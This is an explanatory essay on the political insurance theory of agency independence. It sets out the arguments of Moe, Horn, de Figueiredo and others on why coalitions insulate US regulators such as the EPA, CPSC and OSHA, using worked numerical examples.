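# The Political Insurance Theory of Agency Independence: Why Insulated Agencies Are Created and Later Undone

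## Why a coalition in power worries about its successors

The political insurance theory of agency independence is a political science explanation of why politicians create government agencies that they themselves cannot easily control. An agency here is a public body that carries out a law, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States, where most of the theory's cases come from. According to the theory, people in power expect to lose it one day, so they give the agency some independence while they can. They accept having less say over it in the hope that their opponents will find it hard to wreck.

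A legislature seldom writes the whole policy into the statute. It states a purpose, names or creates an agency, and leaves the agency's officials to settle the rules, permits and penalties. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) gives the usual reason, which is that officials know more than legislators about whether a problem needs regulation and which policy instrument would work. The enacting coalition is the group of legislators, executive and interest groups whose agreement passes the law. It may hold together for only that one bargain, but the agency goes on making policy for years or decades, under whoever holds office.

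In 1970 Congress moved responsibility for US air pollution policy from the Public Health Service to the new EPA, with few procedural requirements and wide latitude in making rules. In 1977 it required the EPA to keep a fuller written record and to state its reasons more clearly. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast traced this history through committee reports and floor debates and concluded that legislators regard such choices of structure and procedure as vitally important.

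A coalition in power worries about its successors partly because they may want to undo its work. In a passage of the Federalist Papers quoted by de Figueiredo (2001) in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, Alexander Hamilton warned that a new office-holder often regards undoing his predecessor's work as "the best proof he can give of his capacity and desert". Terry Moe, the political scientist whose essays of 1989 to 1991 set out the modern theory, wrote that a winning group can design whatever structure it likes but "does not own what it creates". Control passes to whoever holds authority next. Scholars call the chance that opponents will replace the current coalition political uncertainty.

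Successors can weaken an agency without repealing any law. Repeal is often out of their reach because American law-making has several veto points, meaning people or bodies that must consent to a change in the law. These include at least the House, the Senate and the president. But a president who dislikes an agency can take easier steps, such as appointing a head who opposes its purpose, proposing a smaller budget, or holding up its rules.

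### Two kinds of drift

An agency can move away from its creators' wishes for two quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Bureaucratic drift is a shift in policy caused by an agency's own officials, who have their own aims. Gersen reports a possible example from the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare. The political scientist Steven Balla studied how the agency handled public comments on a new system for paying doctors. He found it more responsive to physicians who expected to lose fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. The finding does not show why the officials acted this way, but a coalition worries about this kind of drift even when it expects to stay in power forever.

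Coalition drift is a shift in an agency's policy that occurs when new politicians take control of the agency. (Gersen calls it "legislative drift".) In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whose term carried over from the Hoover administration, to resign, arguing that commissioners he chose himself would better carry out his aims. Humphrey declined and Roosevelt fired him. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) opens with this episode. It shows how coalition drift works, because Roosevelt set out to change policy by changing the people and left the statute alone. It is a weaker example of successors betraying an agency's founders, since Roosevelt belonged to the party that had created the FTC in 1914.

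The politicians who made the original deal may be unable to restore it if one of them prefers the new policy and can veto a return to the old one. McCubbins and colleagues show this with a model of legislators choosing policy in two dimensions, but the main point also holds in one. Suppose the president wants pollution limits at a strictness of 30 out of 100, the Senate wants 50 and the House wants 70. Each can veto any change, and they agree on 50. Officials then write rules that come out at 62. The president and the Senate want to return to 50, but the House prefers 62 and blocks the change. Rules set anywhere between 30 and 70 would also stay in place, because the president would veto stricter rules and the House would veto looser ones.

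If the officials overreach and set policy at 80, all three want a correction, but they now bargain from 80. The House will accept nothing below 60, because 60 is as far from its favourite as 80 is. The new deal therefore falls between 60 and 70, and the three can no longer return to the original 50, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

McCubbins and colleagues argued that legislators may struggle to reverse a policy shift made by wayward officials. The argument is stronger when applied to new politicians. A president who shifts an agency's policy through his appointees can veto any bill that would shift it back, so Congress could force a correction only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A coalition in power therefore has an interest in settling the agency's design before its successors take office.

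Measures that reduce one kind of drift can increase the other. Hearings, budget threats and the president's power to fire the director at will all keep officials in line, but successors inherit these tools. Removing them better protects the agency from successors but makes its officials less accountable. Some devices limit both kinds of drift. Detailed procedures, as de Figueiredo observes in his reading of Moe, constrain both officials and later politicians. But Gersen points out that restrictions set in advance also stop officials from using the expertise for which the legislature turned to them.

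### The insulating devices

Insulation means the design features that make an agency hard for later office-holders to redirect or abolish. Selin recorded 50 structural features of 321 American federal agencies, as the United States Code stood in 2013, and sorted them along two dimensions. The first covers limits on choosing and dismissing decision-makers, and the second covers limits on political review of their decisions. Moe's list, which de Figueiredo summarises, adds the detailed mandate and a larger role for the courts. The table lists the main devices, what each blocks, and the gap each leaves.

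| Device | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | Abolition or redesign by executive order | Repeal or amendment by Congress |
| Detailed mandate | New leaders reinterpreting the agency's purpose | Slow or half-hearted enforcement |
| Fixed terms, often staggered | Replacement of the whole leadership after an election | New appointments as each term ends |
| Removal protection | Dismissal over a disagreement on policy | Dismissal for the causes that the statute names |
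| Party balance on a board | Filling every seat from one party | A working majority for one party |
| Funding outside yearly appropriations | Budget cuts, or threats of them, as a lever on policy | A new law that ends the arrangement |
| Exemption from White House budget review | Presidential screening of the agency's spending requests | Pressure from Congress over the same money |
| Review by courts | Reversing a rule without adequate reasons | Reversing it with a well-documented case |

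Removal protection means that an official can be removed only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. It works best together with fixed terms, which a president could otherwise end at any time. Staggering adds to the effect because the terms expire in different years, as they do at the Farm Credit Administration, so a new president can replace the board only gradually. Party balance rules usually limit how many members may come from one party. For example, no more than three members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may belong to the same party.

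The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews most agencies' budgets before they go to Congress. It also reviews their draft legislation and economically significant rules, so an agency may be exempt from one kind of review but still subject to another. Judges can strike down a new rule if the agency hasn't given good reasons for it, which makes changing policy harder, but they cannot make a reluctant agency enthusiastic about its mission.

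Selin argues that one bundle of these devices, the multi-member commission with fixed terms and removal protection, is a poor guide to independence, though lawyers and political scientists have long treated it as the defining mark. The statutes of the Federal Communications Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission gave their members no explicit removal protection, yet people routinely call both independent. Six bodies inside cabinet departments, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Parole Commission, had such protection. Her own measure of independence led her to stress the less well-known devices that keep an agency's decisions away from political review.

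The presence of such a device in a statute does not prove that the coalition that passed it feared losing power. Legislators may want an agency at arm's length so that it takes the blame for unpopular decisions. Gersen also cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's view that procedures serve fairness, transparency and legitimacy. A limit on how many members of a nuclear safety board may belong to one party could reflect fear of losing power or one of these other motives. To distinguish between them, we need a more exact account of the bargain that explains when coalitions choose these devices and when they do without them.

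### Insulation as insurance

Insulating an agency works like insurance against losing power. The coalition gives up some control, because the devices that stop its opponents from steering the agency also stop the coalition itself. It also gives up some effectiveness, because extra procedures slow the agency down and rigid mandates become outdated. In return, if its opponents win, the programme survives under them in better condition than it otherwise would. De Figueiredo describes this as trading benefits while in power for benefits while out of it.

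A simple two-term example shows when a coalition gains by insulating a programme it creates. The programme is worth 100 a term to the coalition when its allies run it and 20 when its opponents do. Insulation makes it worth 85 a term whoever governs. The coalition holds power in the first term and will keep it in the second with probability *p*.

With insulation, the coalition gets 85 + 85 = 170.

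Without insulation, the coalition gets 100 this term. Next term it gets 100 with probability *p* and 20 otherwise, so its expected total is 100 + 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 120 + 80*p*.

Insulation is the better choice when 170 is more than 120 + 80*p*, that is, when *p* is below 62.5%. A coalition that thinks it has a 50% chance of staying in power should insulate, because not insulating is worth only 160, but at 80% it should not, because not insulating is then worth 184.

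The premium in this example is 15 in the first term, and another 15 in the second if the coalition wins again. The payout, received only after a defeat, is 65, the difference between the insulated programme's value of 85 and the 20 an unprotected programme would be worth under the opponents. The coalition should therefore insulate only when its chance of staying in power is below 62.5%. If heavy procedures cut the insulated programme's value to 70 a term, that threshold drops to 25%, and at 60 or below the coalition should never insulate. If the insulated value stays at 85 but milder opponents would leave the unprotected programme worth 50, the threshold is 40%. Fear of losing office is therefore a reason to insulate only where the opponents are hostile enough and insulation takes little enough from the programme's value. The example also leaves out the possibility that two parties who expect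 to alternate in office may agree to spare each other's programmes.

### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike ordinary insurance, insulating an agency does not pool risk. An insurance company collects premiums from thousands of households and uses them to pay the few that have a fire. The 15 points that the coalition gives up each term are simply lost, through reduced control and worse work by the agency, and the public bears part of that loss. The motive can also differ. Householders buy insurance because they dislike large losses, even though on average they pay in more than they get back. In the example, a coalition with an even chance of re-election gains on average from insulating the agency, so it would do so even if it were indifferent to risk.

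A more serious difference is that no contract guarantees the protection, which depends on later politicians and courts respecting the design. De Figueiredo assumes in his model that insulation lasts for ever, and says that insulation lasting a set number of periods gives similar results. A real coalition does not know how long its insulation will last. Suppose it thinks the insulation has only an even chance of surviving a hostile government, and that the programme is worth 20 if the insulation fails. The threshold in the example then falls from 62.5% to about 37%, so insulation is worthwhile only for a coalition that is fairly sure of defeat.

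Humphrey's case went to the Supreme Court, which held in 1935 that a president could not remove the heads of agencies like the FTC for political reasons. Humphrey had died by then, and his estate was suing for his unpaid salary. The ruling strengthened the position of later commissioners but came too late to keep Humphrey's vote on the commission. A later Court can also narrow the protection that the 1935 Court upheld.

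Whether a statutory clause has force depends on political habit as well as the courts. In the 1980s the Supreme Court ruled against the legislative veto, a clause that lets Congress or part of it overrule an agency without passing a law. Selin reports that hundreds of these clauses remained in the Code decades later, and that agencies generally kept honouring them to avoid quarrels with congressional committees. Presumably a valid clause can likewise lose its force if people stop complying with it.

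The form of government also matters. In a parliamentary system, one majority usually controls both the legislature and the executive, so the next majority can repeal a protective statute about as easily as the last one passed it.

### Four authors and their disagreements

Moe argues that opponents also help design an agency, so its structure reflects their attempts to weaken it as well as its creators' attempts to protect it. Murray Horn, an economist, asks why any group would give its support today in return for benefits that the next legislature could cancel. He treats agency design as the legislators' way of making their promises believable. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, the coalitions that insulate agencies are the electorally weak ones, which seldom expect to govern. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, doubts that protective design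 keeps a reform alive. He looks instead at whether the reform leads people to make new investments and alliances that they will want to defend.

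## Moe: agencies shaped by fear of opponents and by the opponents themselves

Moe's account starts with interest groups. Legislators write the statutes, but in his view the more basic question is which structures an agency's supporters and opponents ask them for. Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on his 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, quotes the essay's central claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." (Adam Brown, who hosts the notes, does not vouch for their accuracy.) Moe was arguing against an older school of public administration, which, as de Figueiredo explains, wanted government bodies to imitate private ones and treated agency design as a technical matter.

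Suppose a consumer group secures a new safety agency and has no opponents to worry about. It would like to bind the agency with rules, but the officials know more than the group about products and hazards, so rules can control them only imperfectly. Moe thinks the group would therefore staff the agency with professionals, whose training makes their behaviour fairly predictable, and give them reasonable autonomy.

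Under political uncertainty, the group instead wants a detailed mandate and rigid decision procedures. It resists provisions for political oversight, tries to limit the number and power of political appointees, seeks to place the agency in a friendly part of the government, and shifts disputes towards the courts. It also relies more heavily on professionals, this time because they tend to resist political interference in their work.

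Professional staffing is therefore a poor test of Moe's theory, since a group would want it with or without opponents. A rigid mandate is better evidence because it takes away the discretion that makes experts worth hiring. Moe describes this kind of design as one a group would "never favor on technical grounds alone".

### Opponents help to write the design

Winners usually have to compromise to pass their bill. They bargain with groups that would prefer no agency at all, and those groups ask for structures that will make it work badly. These opponents want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency, with appointment and personnel rules that allow political direction. They ask for procedures that let them submit evidence, appeal and delay. They also want the agency to be required to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences, which take time to produce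 and give critics something to dispute.

Moe's account differs from that of McCubbins and colleagues, in which legislators use procedure to keep officials faithful to the bargain behind the law. Moe argues that the coalition that enacts the law can include people who hope the agency fails, so an agency that performs badly may be doing what part of the coalition intended.

Moe later made a stronger claim in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), writing that winners can impose the institutions they want on the losers, who cannot walk away from a public agency as they could from a bad business deal. Taken literally, this leaves winners no reason to bargain with opponents. The two positions are consistent if the 2005 passage describes a coalition that already has all the support it needs. The concessions opponents can get then depend on how much the winners need their votes, and winners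 will often need some of those votes when a law must pass several veto points.

It can be hard to tell which side asked for a given feature. Moe's winners favour a large role for the courts because it keeps decisions away from politicians, while his opponents favour rights of appeal because appeals slow the agency down. Both preferences lead to a statute that encourages lawsuits. Someone who read only the final text could attribute almost any burdensome procedure to either side, and the theory would then fit every agency. The two sides differ openly on political access, which winners want to close off and opponents want to keep open. For most other features, only the record of who lobbied for what can show which side was responsible.

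### Legislators, presidents and officials

According to Moe, legislators seldom resist insulation, even though it takes power from them too. The winning group presses them to put its victory beyond political reach. Power over an agency can also be a nuisance, because both sides will keep demanding that legislators use it, and serious oversight takes time that they can put to better use. They do value "particularized control", the ability to step in on a specific matter for a specific constituent or group.

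Presidents are harder for interest groups to satisfy. The public holds them responsible for the performance of the whole government, and Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, add that presidents want to be remembered as strong leaders and have only four or eight years to earn that reputation. They therefore want a coherent bureaucracy directed from the centre, and they add their own layer of structure to whatever the legislature has designed. Such a bureaucracy is close to what a management textbook would recommend, but it would also let the next president take away what a group has won.

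Once the agency opens, its officials become political actors with their own interests. Like the winners, career staff want to reduce their uncertainty about what future politicians will do to them, and so they seek autonomy. This suits the winners only while the staff believe in the agency's mission, so the winners have a reason to care about who gets hired.

The struggle over an agency's structure continues after enactment. Opponents look for chances to add restrictions or open the agency to outside control, supporters have to be ready to defend it, and presidents try to align it with their priorities. Moe still argues that the choices made at the founding normally last longer and matter more than later ones.

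### Three agencies from the early 1970s

Moe applied the argument to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the EPA. He attributed their novel designs to a shift in political power that had brought new groups into the politics of agency structure.

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to protect the public from dangerous household goods. Consumer advocates wanted an independent body, while the Nixon administration wanted to keep product safety inside the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). The advocates won on this point, and Congress placed the commission outside HEW. The statute provided for five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, whom a president could dismiss only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Donald Trump nevertheless dismissed three commissioners in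 2025. The statute also required the commission to send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time.

But the same statute required the commission to invite outsiders to draft safety standards before writing its own. Trade associations were among the groups best equipped to do this, so regulated firms gained influence over the agency's central task, as Moe would expect opponents to want. He concluded that structure at the CPSC was "a means of political attack and defense". In 1981, early in the Reagan presidency, Congress dropped the drafting procedure but told the commission to rely on voluntary industry standards where adequate and to compare costs with benefits before issuing a safety rule.

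Moe argues that both sides handicapped OSHA. Labour unions feared that later governments would not enforce the law, so they imposed what he calls "agency-forcing mechanisms" through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. For example, the Act required the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing consensus standards within two years unless they would not improve safety, and it let workers request an inspection when they suspected a serious violation. Such protections can have drawbacks. Under the two-year deadline, OSHA adopted standards wholesale, many of them trivial, and in 1978 it revoked hundreds of them.

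Moe argues that business used its bargaining power to impose an "ingeniously fragmented" set of arrangements. Unions had wanted the Department of Labor in charge, but business groups and their allies objected to one department writing the rules, inspecting workplaces and judging disputes, and Congress divided the work. The Department of Labor wrote the rules and carried out inspections, HEW housed a research institute, and a separate three-member commission heard employers' challenges to citations. States could also run their own programmes with federal approval.

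Nixon assembled the EPA in 1970 from parts of several departments, through a reorganisation plan that Congress allowed to take effect. He put it under a single administrator whom a president could dismiss at will. Environmental groups and their allies in Congress protected their interests through the laws that the agency was to carry out. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 set deadlines, required a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars, and let citizens sue the agency for failing to perform a mandatory duty.

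In 1971 the White House responded by making the EPA send important draft rules to OMB, which circulated them to other departments for comment. Moe calls the resulting agency "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy". Its head had little protection from removal by the president. Most of the agency's insulation came from its mandates, which anyone looking only at the removal rules would miss.

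These cases show that the forces Moe describes can operate together in one agency, but they are weaker evidence of how common the pattern is. All three agencies regulate business, date from the same few years, and faced wealthy, organised opponents. Agencies that pay benefits to farmers or veterans have no comparable group trying to cripple them, so the part of the theory about opponents may explain little about them.

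### Could a new majority simply repeal the insulation?

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, raises a difficulty with Moe's account. An election that brings the opponents of an agency's creators into office may also give them the votes to repeal the fixed terms, detailed mandates and other rules meant to constrain them. The creators would then lose that protection when they needed it.

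Moe and Michael Caldwell had given an answer in 1994, which de Figueiredo quotes at length. They argued that the veto points that make an American law hard to pass also make it hard to reverse, so a group briefly in power should write both its policy and the policy's insulation into statute. They considered the survival of anything that became law "virtually guaranteed".

In 2005 Moe added that defending an agency takes far less support than creating one, because creating it requires a majority at every veto point, while blocking its abolition requires control of only one. The defenders can be a weaker coalition than the founders, a different one, or a few legislators with their own reasons for protecting the agency. The original alliance can therefore break up without putting the agency's legal existence at risk.

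A simple calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that at each election the opponents have an even chance of winning the House, the Senate and the presidency, and that the three results are independent. Their chance of winning all three is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. In a two-party parliament where one majority is enough to change the law, their chance of winning that majority would be one in two.

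On these assumptions, opponents who win the presidency will still lack control of at least one chamber of Congress three times out of four. Insulation can therefore be worth having even if it would fail against opponents who controlled the presidency and both chambers.

The guarantee looks weaker over a longer period. Across five such elections, the chance that the opponents control everything at least once is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%, compared with about 97% in the parliament. Real elections are not independent, since a good year for a party tends to help it everywhere, and that raises the 49% figure. In practice, most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which reduces the chance that control leads to repeal. Still, "virtually guaranteed" is too strong. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of the oldest independent regulators, in 1995. The 1981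 changes to the CPSC passed as part of a large budget law, which suggests that opponents can get past the veto points without winning a separate vote on the agency.

Lewis concludes that creating an agency by statute is not enough to make it last. He argues that agencies insulated from the president tend to produce policies closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to abolish them.

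The veto-point reply has another limit, because the same obstacles also protect what a president does without passing a law. Moe and Howell show this with a model in which the president wants to move policy further than Congress does. For example, on a scale of regulatory strictness from 0 to 100, current policy might stand at 80, while the median member of Congress wants 60 and the president wants 20. A legislator at 40 holds the vote that decides whether Congress can override a veto.

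If only legislation can change the policy, Congress passes a bill at 60 and the president signs it, since 60 is nearer to his ideal than 80. If he can act alone, he moves the policy to 40. Congress would prefer 60, but he would veto that bill and the members at 40 or below would sustain the veto. He doesn't go further because if he ordered 30, the legislator at 40 would vote to override his veto of any bill setting the policy between 30 and 50. Congress would then choose a policy just below 50, which is worse for him than 40.

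The president therefore gains 20 points because reversing him requires a law. Insulation helps the winners when it limits what he can order, for instance by setting a standard in the statute or by preventing him from firing the official who must sign the rule. On any question the statute leaves open, the veto points protect his decision from being reversed.

### Parliamentary government

If formal insulation lasts because of veto points, it should work badly where there are few of them. Moe and Caldwell drew this conclusion for two-party parliamentary systems, where a new government can remove fixed terms and rigid procedures with an ordinary majority. A government in such a system has little reason to adopt these structures, because they would make the agency clumsier without protecting its policies from the next government.

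According to Lewis's summary, Moe and Caldwell expected such governments to protect their policies by making repeal unpopular. A government can bring the benefits forward, so that people are already receiving them when its opponents take office. It can also spread the benefits widely enough that its opponents' own voters would lose from repeal, or help the recipients organise so that they can resist attacks on the policy. A new pension scheme, for instance, could start paying at once, cover supporters of both parties, and give pensioners' associations a formal part in running it.

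These methods protect the policy more directly than the agency. A later government could keep paying the pensions and still abolish the body that administers them. The methods also suit safety regulation less well, because it imposes visible costs on a few firms, while the people it saves from accidents cannot be identified and organised.

The two systems also differ less than they first appear to. Where several parties must govern together, each partner may be able to block a repeal, which is presumably why Moe and Caldwell limited the claim to two-party systems. An American coalition can also use the parliamentary methods alongside the formal ones. When an insulated American agency survives a change of government, its organised clients may have protected it as much as its statute did.

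### The missing variation

Moe explains why democratic politics pushes public agencies away from the designs an efficiency expert would choose, but not why some agencies end up with much more protection than others. De Figueiredo attributes this gap to Moe's original aim, which was to answer scholars who judged public bodies by the standards of private firms. To do that, Moe only had to show that politics affects structure at all, so he could treat uncertainty, compromise and fear of the state as constant features of democratic life.

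How much winners have to fear from their opponents varies between countries and groups. De Figueiredo points to Japan, where the Liberal Democrats held power continuously from 1955 to 1992, so officeholders had much less reason to fear their successors than those in the United States did. Groups within one country also differ in how often they can expect to win, as business and environmental interests did in the United States before the Second World War. The opponents' influence on an agency's design should also vary with how many of their votes the winners need. Moe's argument implies that these differences matter, but it gives no rule for predicting which winners will insulate an agency and which will keep control for themselves.

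## Horn: agency design as a way to make political bargains last

In *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), Murray Horn argues that legislators choose arrangements for public bodies that make a law's benefits last, because this makes the law worth more to its supporters. He wanted to explain, as he writes in the book's *Introduction* (1995), why so many countries have these arrangements and why they have lasted so long, when critics complain that they give staff weak incentives and let public bodies escape the control of elected politicians. Horn was Secretary to the New Zealand Treasury, and the book grew out of his Harvard thesis.

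### What a lasting law is worth

Horn treats legislation as an exchange. Legislators want electoral support, and the private interests that a law affects, which he calls constituents, want benefits or lower costs. Johnson, in *Murray Horn Revisited*, stresses that the two sides often benefit at different times. Legislators may gain support as soon as they pass the law, while constituents' benefits arrive over many years. Constituents who look ahead will therefore offer less support for a law that may not last.

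Suppose a law promises an industry $10 million a year, starting a year from now, and the industry discounts future money at 5% a year. If the payments were certain to continue forever, the promise would be worth $200 million today. If there is a 10% chance each year that politicians will end the payments for good, it is worth only $60 million. The formula is *bq*/(1 + *r* − *q*), where *b* is the yearly benefit, *r* is the discount rate and *q* is the chance that the payments survive each year. If legislators can cut the yearly risk to 2%, the value rises to $140 million, and the industry has more than twice as much reason to support those legislators even though the yearly payment is the same.

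Legislators cannot promise that nobody will ever repeal a law, but they can have it administered by a body that later politicians will find hard to control. In *Binding successors*, a review of Horn's book, Hawke says that much of the argument depends on the distinction between the coalition that enacts a law and the "incumbent coalition", meaning whoever holds power later.

Unlike the coalition in the insurance example, which valued the programme for its own sake, Horn's legislators need not care about the policy as long as their constituents do. The coalition feared its opponents, but Horn's legislators may also want to limit their own power to change the policy when they expect to win the next election, because constituents can fear that the same legislators will change their minds.

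### The argument about courts

Horn's idea has a forerunner in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), in which the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner asked why politicians put up with judges they cannot control. If judges followed the sitting legislature's wishes, legislators could cancel an old bargain by having the courts reinterpret the statute, without repealing it. Landes and Posner argued that independent judges would apply the law as its enactors had meant it, so interest groups could count on a law until a later legislature made the effort to repeal it. Each legislature loses some influence over old laws but can offer more valuable new ones.

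The argument assumes that independent judges will enforce what the legislature agreed. In India, according to *Independent Judiciary and Rent Seeking*, judges instead blocked laws that transferred wealth between groups. In response, Parliament protected its bargains by amending the constitution to create the Ninth Schedule, a list of favoured laws that the courts could not review.

Horn extends this logic from judges to administrators. An agency writes rules, spends money and inspects premises, so its officials have many more chances than a judge to depart from the original bargain. A coalition that insulates them from later politicians may also be unable to correct them itself.

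### Four costs

In Horn's account, the coalition therefore weighs four "transaction costs", an economist's term for the costs of making a bargain and getting people to keep it.

- **Decision-making costs** are the time and effort that legislators spend on agreeing the details, and that constituents later spend on taking part in the agency's decisions. A legislature that set a separate emission limit for every type of factory would have little time for anything else. If it leaves the limits to an agency, firms and environmental groups must pay lawyers and scientists to argue their case there.
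- **Agency costs** arise because administrators may not share the coalition's aims. They include the cost of selecting officials, monitoring them and correcting them, plus the losses that remain. If a farm subsidy office pays the wrong farmers despite regular audits, both the audits and the misdirected money are agency costs.
- **Commitment costs** are the support that legislators lose because constituents doubt that a law will last. New Zealand's Labour government passed an Employment Equity Act in 1990 to raise pay in jobs done mainly by women. The National Party won the election that October and repealed the Act before the end of the year. Women's groups would have reason to offer less for a similar promise next time.
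- **Uncertainty costs** arise because constituents don't know who will gain or lose from a law, even if it lasts. A cautious worker will value a pension with a fixed formula above one that an official sets case by case, even if the average payment is the same.

A measure that lowers one cost can raise another. Writing the pension formula into the law reduces uncertainty and leaves officials less room to misbehave, but it takes up legislators' time. The *Series editors' preface* (1995) describes the coalition's task as matching instruments to problems so as to minimise its total costs. Only the coalition's costs count, and Johnson observes that it may choose a design with little regard for fairness or efficiency.

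By this reasoning, how much a law should settle in advance depends on whose interests are at stake. Legislators can leave more to officials when a few constituents have a lot at stake, because those constituents can protect their own interests at the agency. When many cautious people each gain a little, Hawke says, legislators can expect little gratitude for anything they haven't specified in the statute.

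### Matching the organisation to the task

The regulatory commission suits tasks in which the affected interests can watch the agency themselves. Horn's chapter *Regulatory institutions* (1995), which covers only American agencies, points out that regulated firms have much to gain from taking part and can do so fairly cheaply. The job market provides a second check, because lawyers in the agency and in private practice may work on opposite sides of the same case, which lets outside employers see how well a regulator performs. With these two checks on officials, the coalition has less need for close political control and can more safely insulate the agency from later politicians.

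But both checks favour whoever can afford to use them. They will hold a safety agency to its purpose only if consumers or workers can pay for lawyers as good as the firms', and a regulator who hopes for a job in the industry may see little to gain from upsetting it.

Tax-financed bureaus, called departments in New Zealand, handle tasks such as defence, justice and foreign relations. In *Bureaus and the budget* (1995), Horn explains that taxpayers and beneficiaries are both very large groups whose members each have a small stake in any one bureau, so few of them will monitor it. The coalition therefore has to rely on other safeguards, such as spending mandates that only a new law can change and civil service rules that protect staff.

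Hawke considers Horn's explanation of those rules a highlight of the book. Under a merit system, officials win their posts by competitive examination and politicians cannot easily dismiss them, so a later government cannot fill the bureau with its own supporters. Protected officials might stop trying, but graded salaries, promotion and a pension give them a reason to work. In *Basic theory and method* (1995), Horn accepts that people may join the civil service to serve the public, but expects them to work harder if effort improves their chance of promotion.

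A state-owned enterprise sells what it produces, and its revenue is somewhat related to its costs. *Public enterprise versus public bureau* (1995) uses this to distinguish it from a bureau, which gets its money mainly from taxes. Because customers pay, the enterprise doesn't need a yearly appropriation, and its accounts give legislators some idea of its performance. It usually has a board with some independence from the legislature, and it faces fewer civil service rules than a bureau does.

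Horn's *Public versus private enterprise* (1995) reports that state enterprises cluster in the same sectors across many countries, including post, railways, electricity and gas. Legislators could have left these services to regulated private companies, and commitment costs may be one reason they often haven't. A company cannot move its gas pipes once they are laid, so politicians can then please voters by holding prices down. Investors who foresee this will stay away or demand a high return, and public ownership removes the need to convince them.

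### The trade-off between the two kinds of drift

Horn had worked out part of this argument with the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle in a 1989 commentary on the article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. They argued that a coalition cannot fully prevent both kinds of drift, because the next legislature inherits the tools that keep an agency responsive to the current one.

The industry in the earlier example might have to choose between an agency under close legislative control and an insulated one. The closely controlled agency pays the full $10 million a year, but each year there is a 10% risk that a new majority ends the payments, so the law is worth $60 million to the industry. With the insulated agency, the yearly risk is only 2%, but officials divert a fifth of the money to projects they prefer. The industry then gets $8 million a year, and the law is worth $112 million, so it should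 prefer the insulated agency. If politics were calmer and close control carried a yearly risk of only 3%, the law would be worth about $121 million under the closely controlled agency, which would then be the better choice.

Legislators seem to consider future as well as present party control when they set an agency's discretion. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) reported strong evidence of this in American trade laws from 1890 to 1990. Deadlines can partly ease the trade-off by making an agency write its rules while its creators still hold power. Gersen warns that unreasonable deadlines can lead to bad decisions that courts or legislatures later overturn.

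### Can procedures hold an agency to the bargain?

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast were more hopeful. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) argued that legislators can "stack the deck" by giving favoured groups an advantage in the agency's proceedings that outlasts the coalition. Their 1989 article described structure and process as an advance agreement between legislators and the president that limits how far each can later exploit the agency for its own ends.

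The burden of proof is one such procedure. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show that it is safe and effective. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to show that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Inconclusive evidence therefore keeps a new drug off the market, but it did not allow the EPA to restrict an existing chemical. A new agency head must apply the same burden of proof, whatever his or her views.

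Another procedure is notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made the usual way of writing federal rules. The agency publishes a draft, interested groups respond, and their evidence becomes part of the record on which the agency must base its decision. The delay also gives groups time to complain to Congress if the agency strays from the original bargain. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had compared such complaints to fire alarms, because they alert legislators to problems without requiring them to monitor the agency themselves.

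Horn and Shepsle's trade-off reveals a weakness here, because the alarm alerts current legislators, not the coalition that enacted the law. If current legislators dislike the original bargain, they may welcome the agency's departure from it. The enacting coalition then depends on the courts. Gersen reports a similar criticism from other scholars, who argued that procedures control an agency only if the coalition gives clear guidance, designs the procedures to last, and can rely on judges to enforce them. He adds that an agency and an interest group may both prefer something other than what legislators wanted, in which case no one raises the alarm.

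Balla's Medicare study, *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, also counts against the strong version of the claim, since notice and comment did not give the reform's intended beneficiaries an advantage. Balla concluded only that this procedure did not seem to give Congress influence over the agency, not that Congress had none. One payment reform is limited evidence, but procedures seem better suited to preventing action than to securing a particular result. Gersen similarly doubts that even elaborate procedures can dictate the content of policy, except perhaps where the aim is clearly to deregulate. A coalition that wanted vigorous regulation would gain less from procedures than one that wanted the agency not to act.

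### Where Horn and Moe part

Horn thinks an agency's design serves its makers about as well as their constraints allow, whereas Moe thinks some of it is sabotage by opponents. The CPSC's duty to invite outsiders to draft safety standards can fit either account. Moe saw it as a concession that gave regulated firms influence over the agency. By Horn's reasoning, Congress may have wanted to save a small agency time by letting it use the knowledge of people with a large stake in the result.

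The difference shrinks once we consider Horn's "net" political support, which counts the opposition that a law provokes as well as the gratitude it earns. Weakening an agency to quieten business may then benefit legislators on balance, and Moe's sabotage becomes another concession they are willing to make.

If Horn is right, an agency's task should largely determine its form, so agencies that do similar work should look alike even in countries with different politics. If Moe is right, its form should depend on how strong the law's opponents were when it passed. The clustering of state enterprises supports Horn, while the division of OSHA's work among three bodies after business objected supports Moe.

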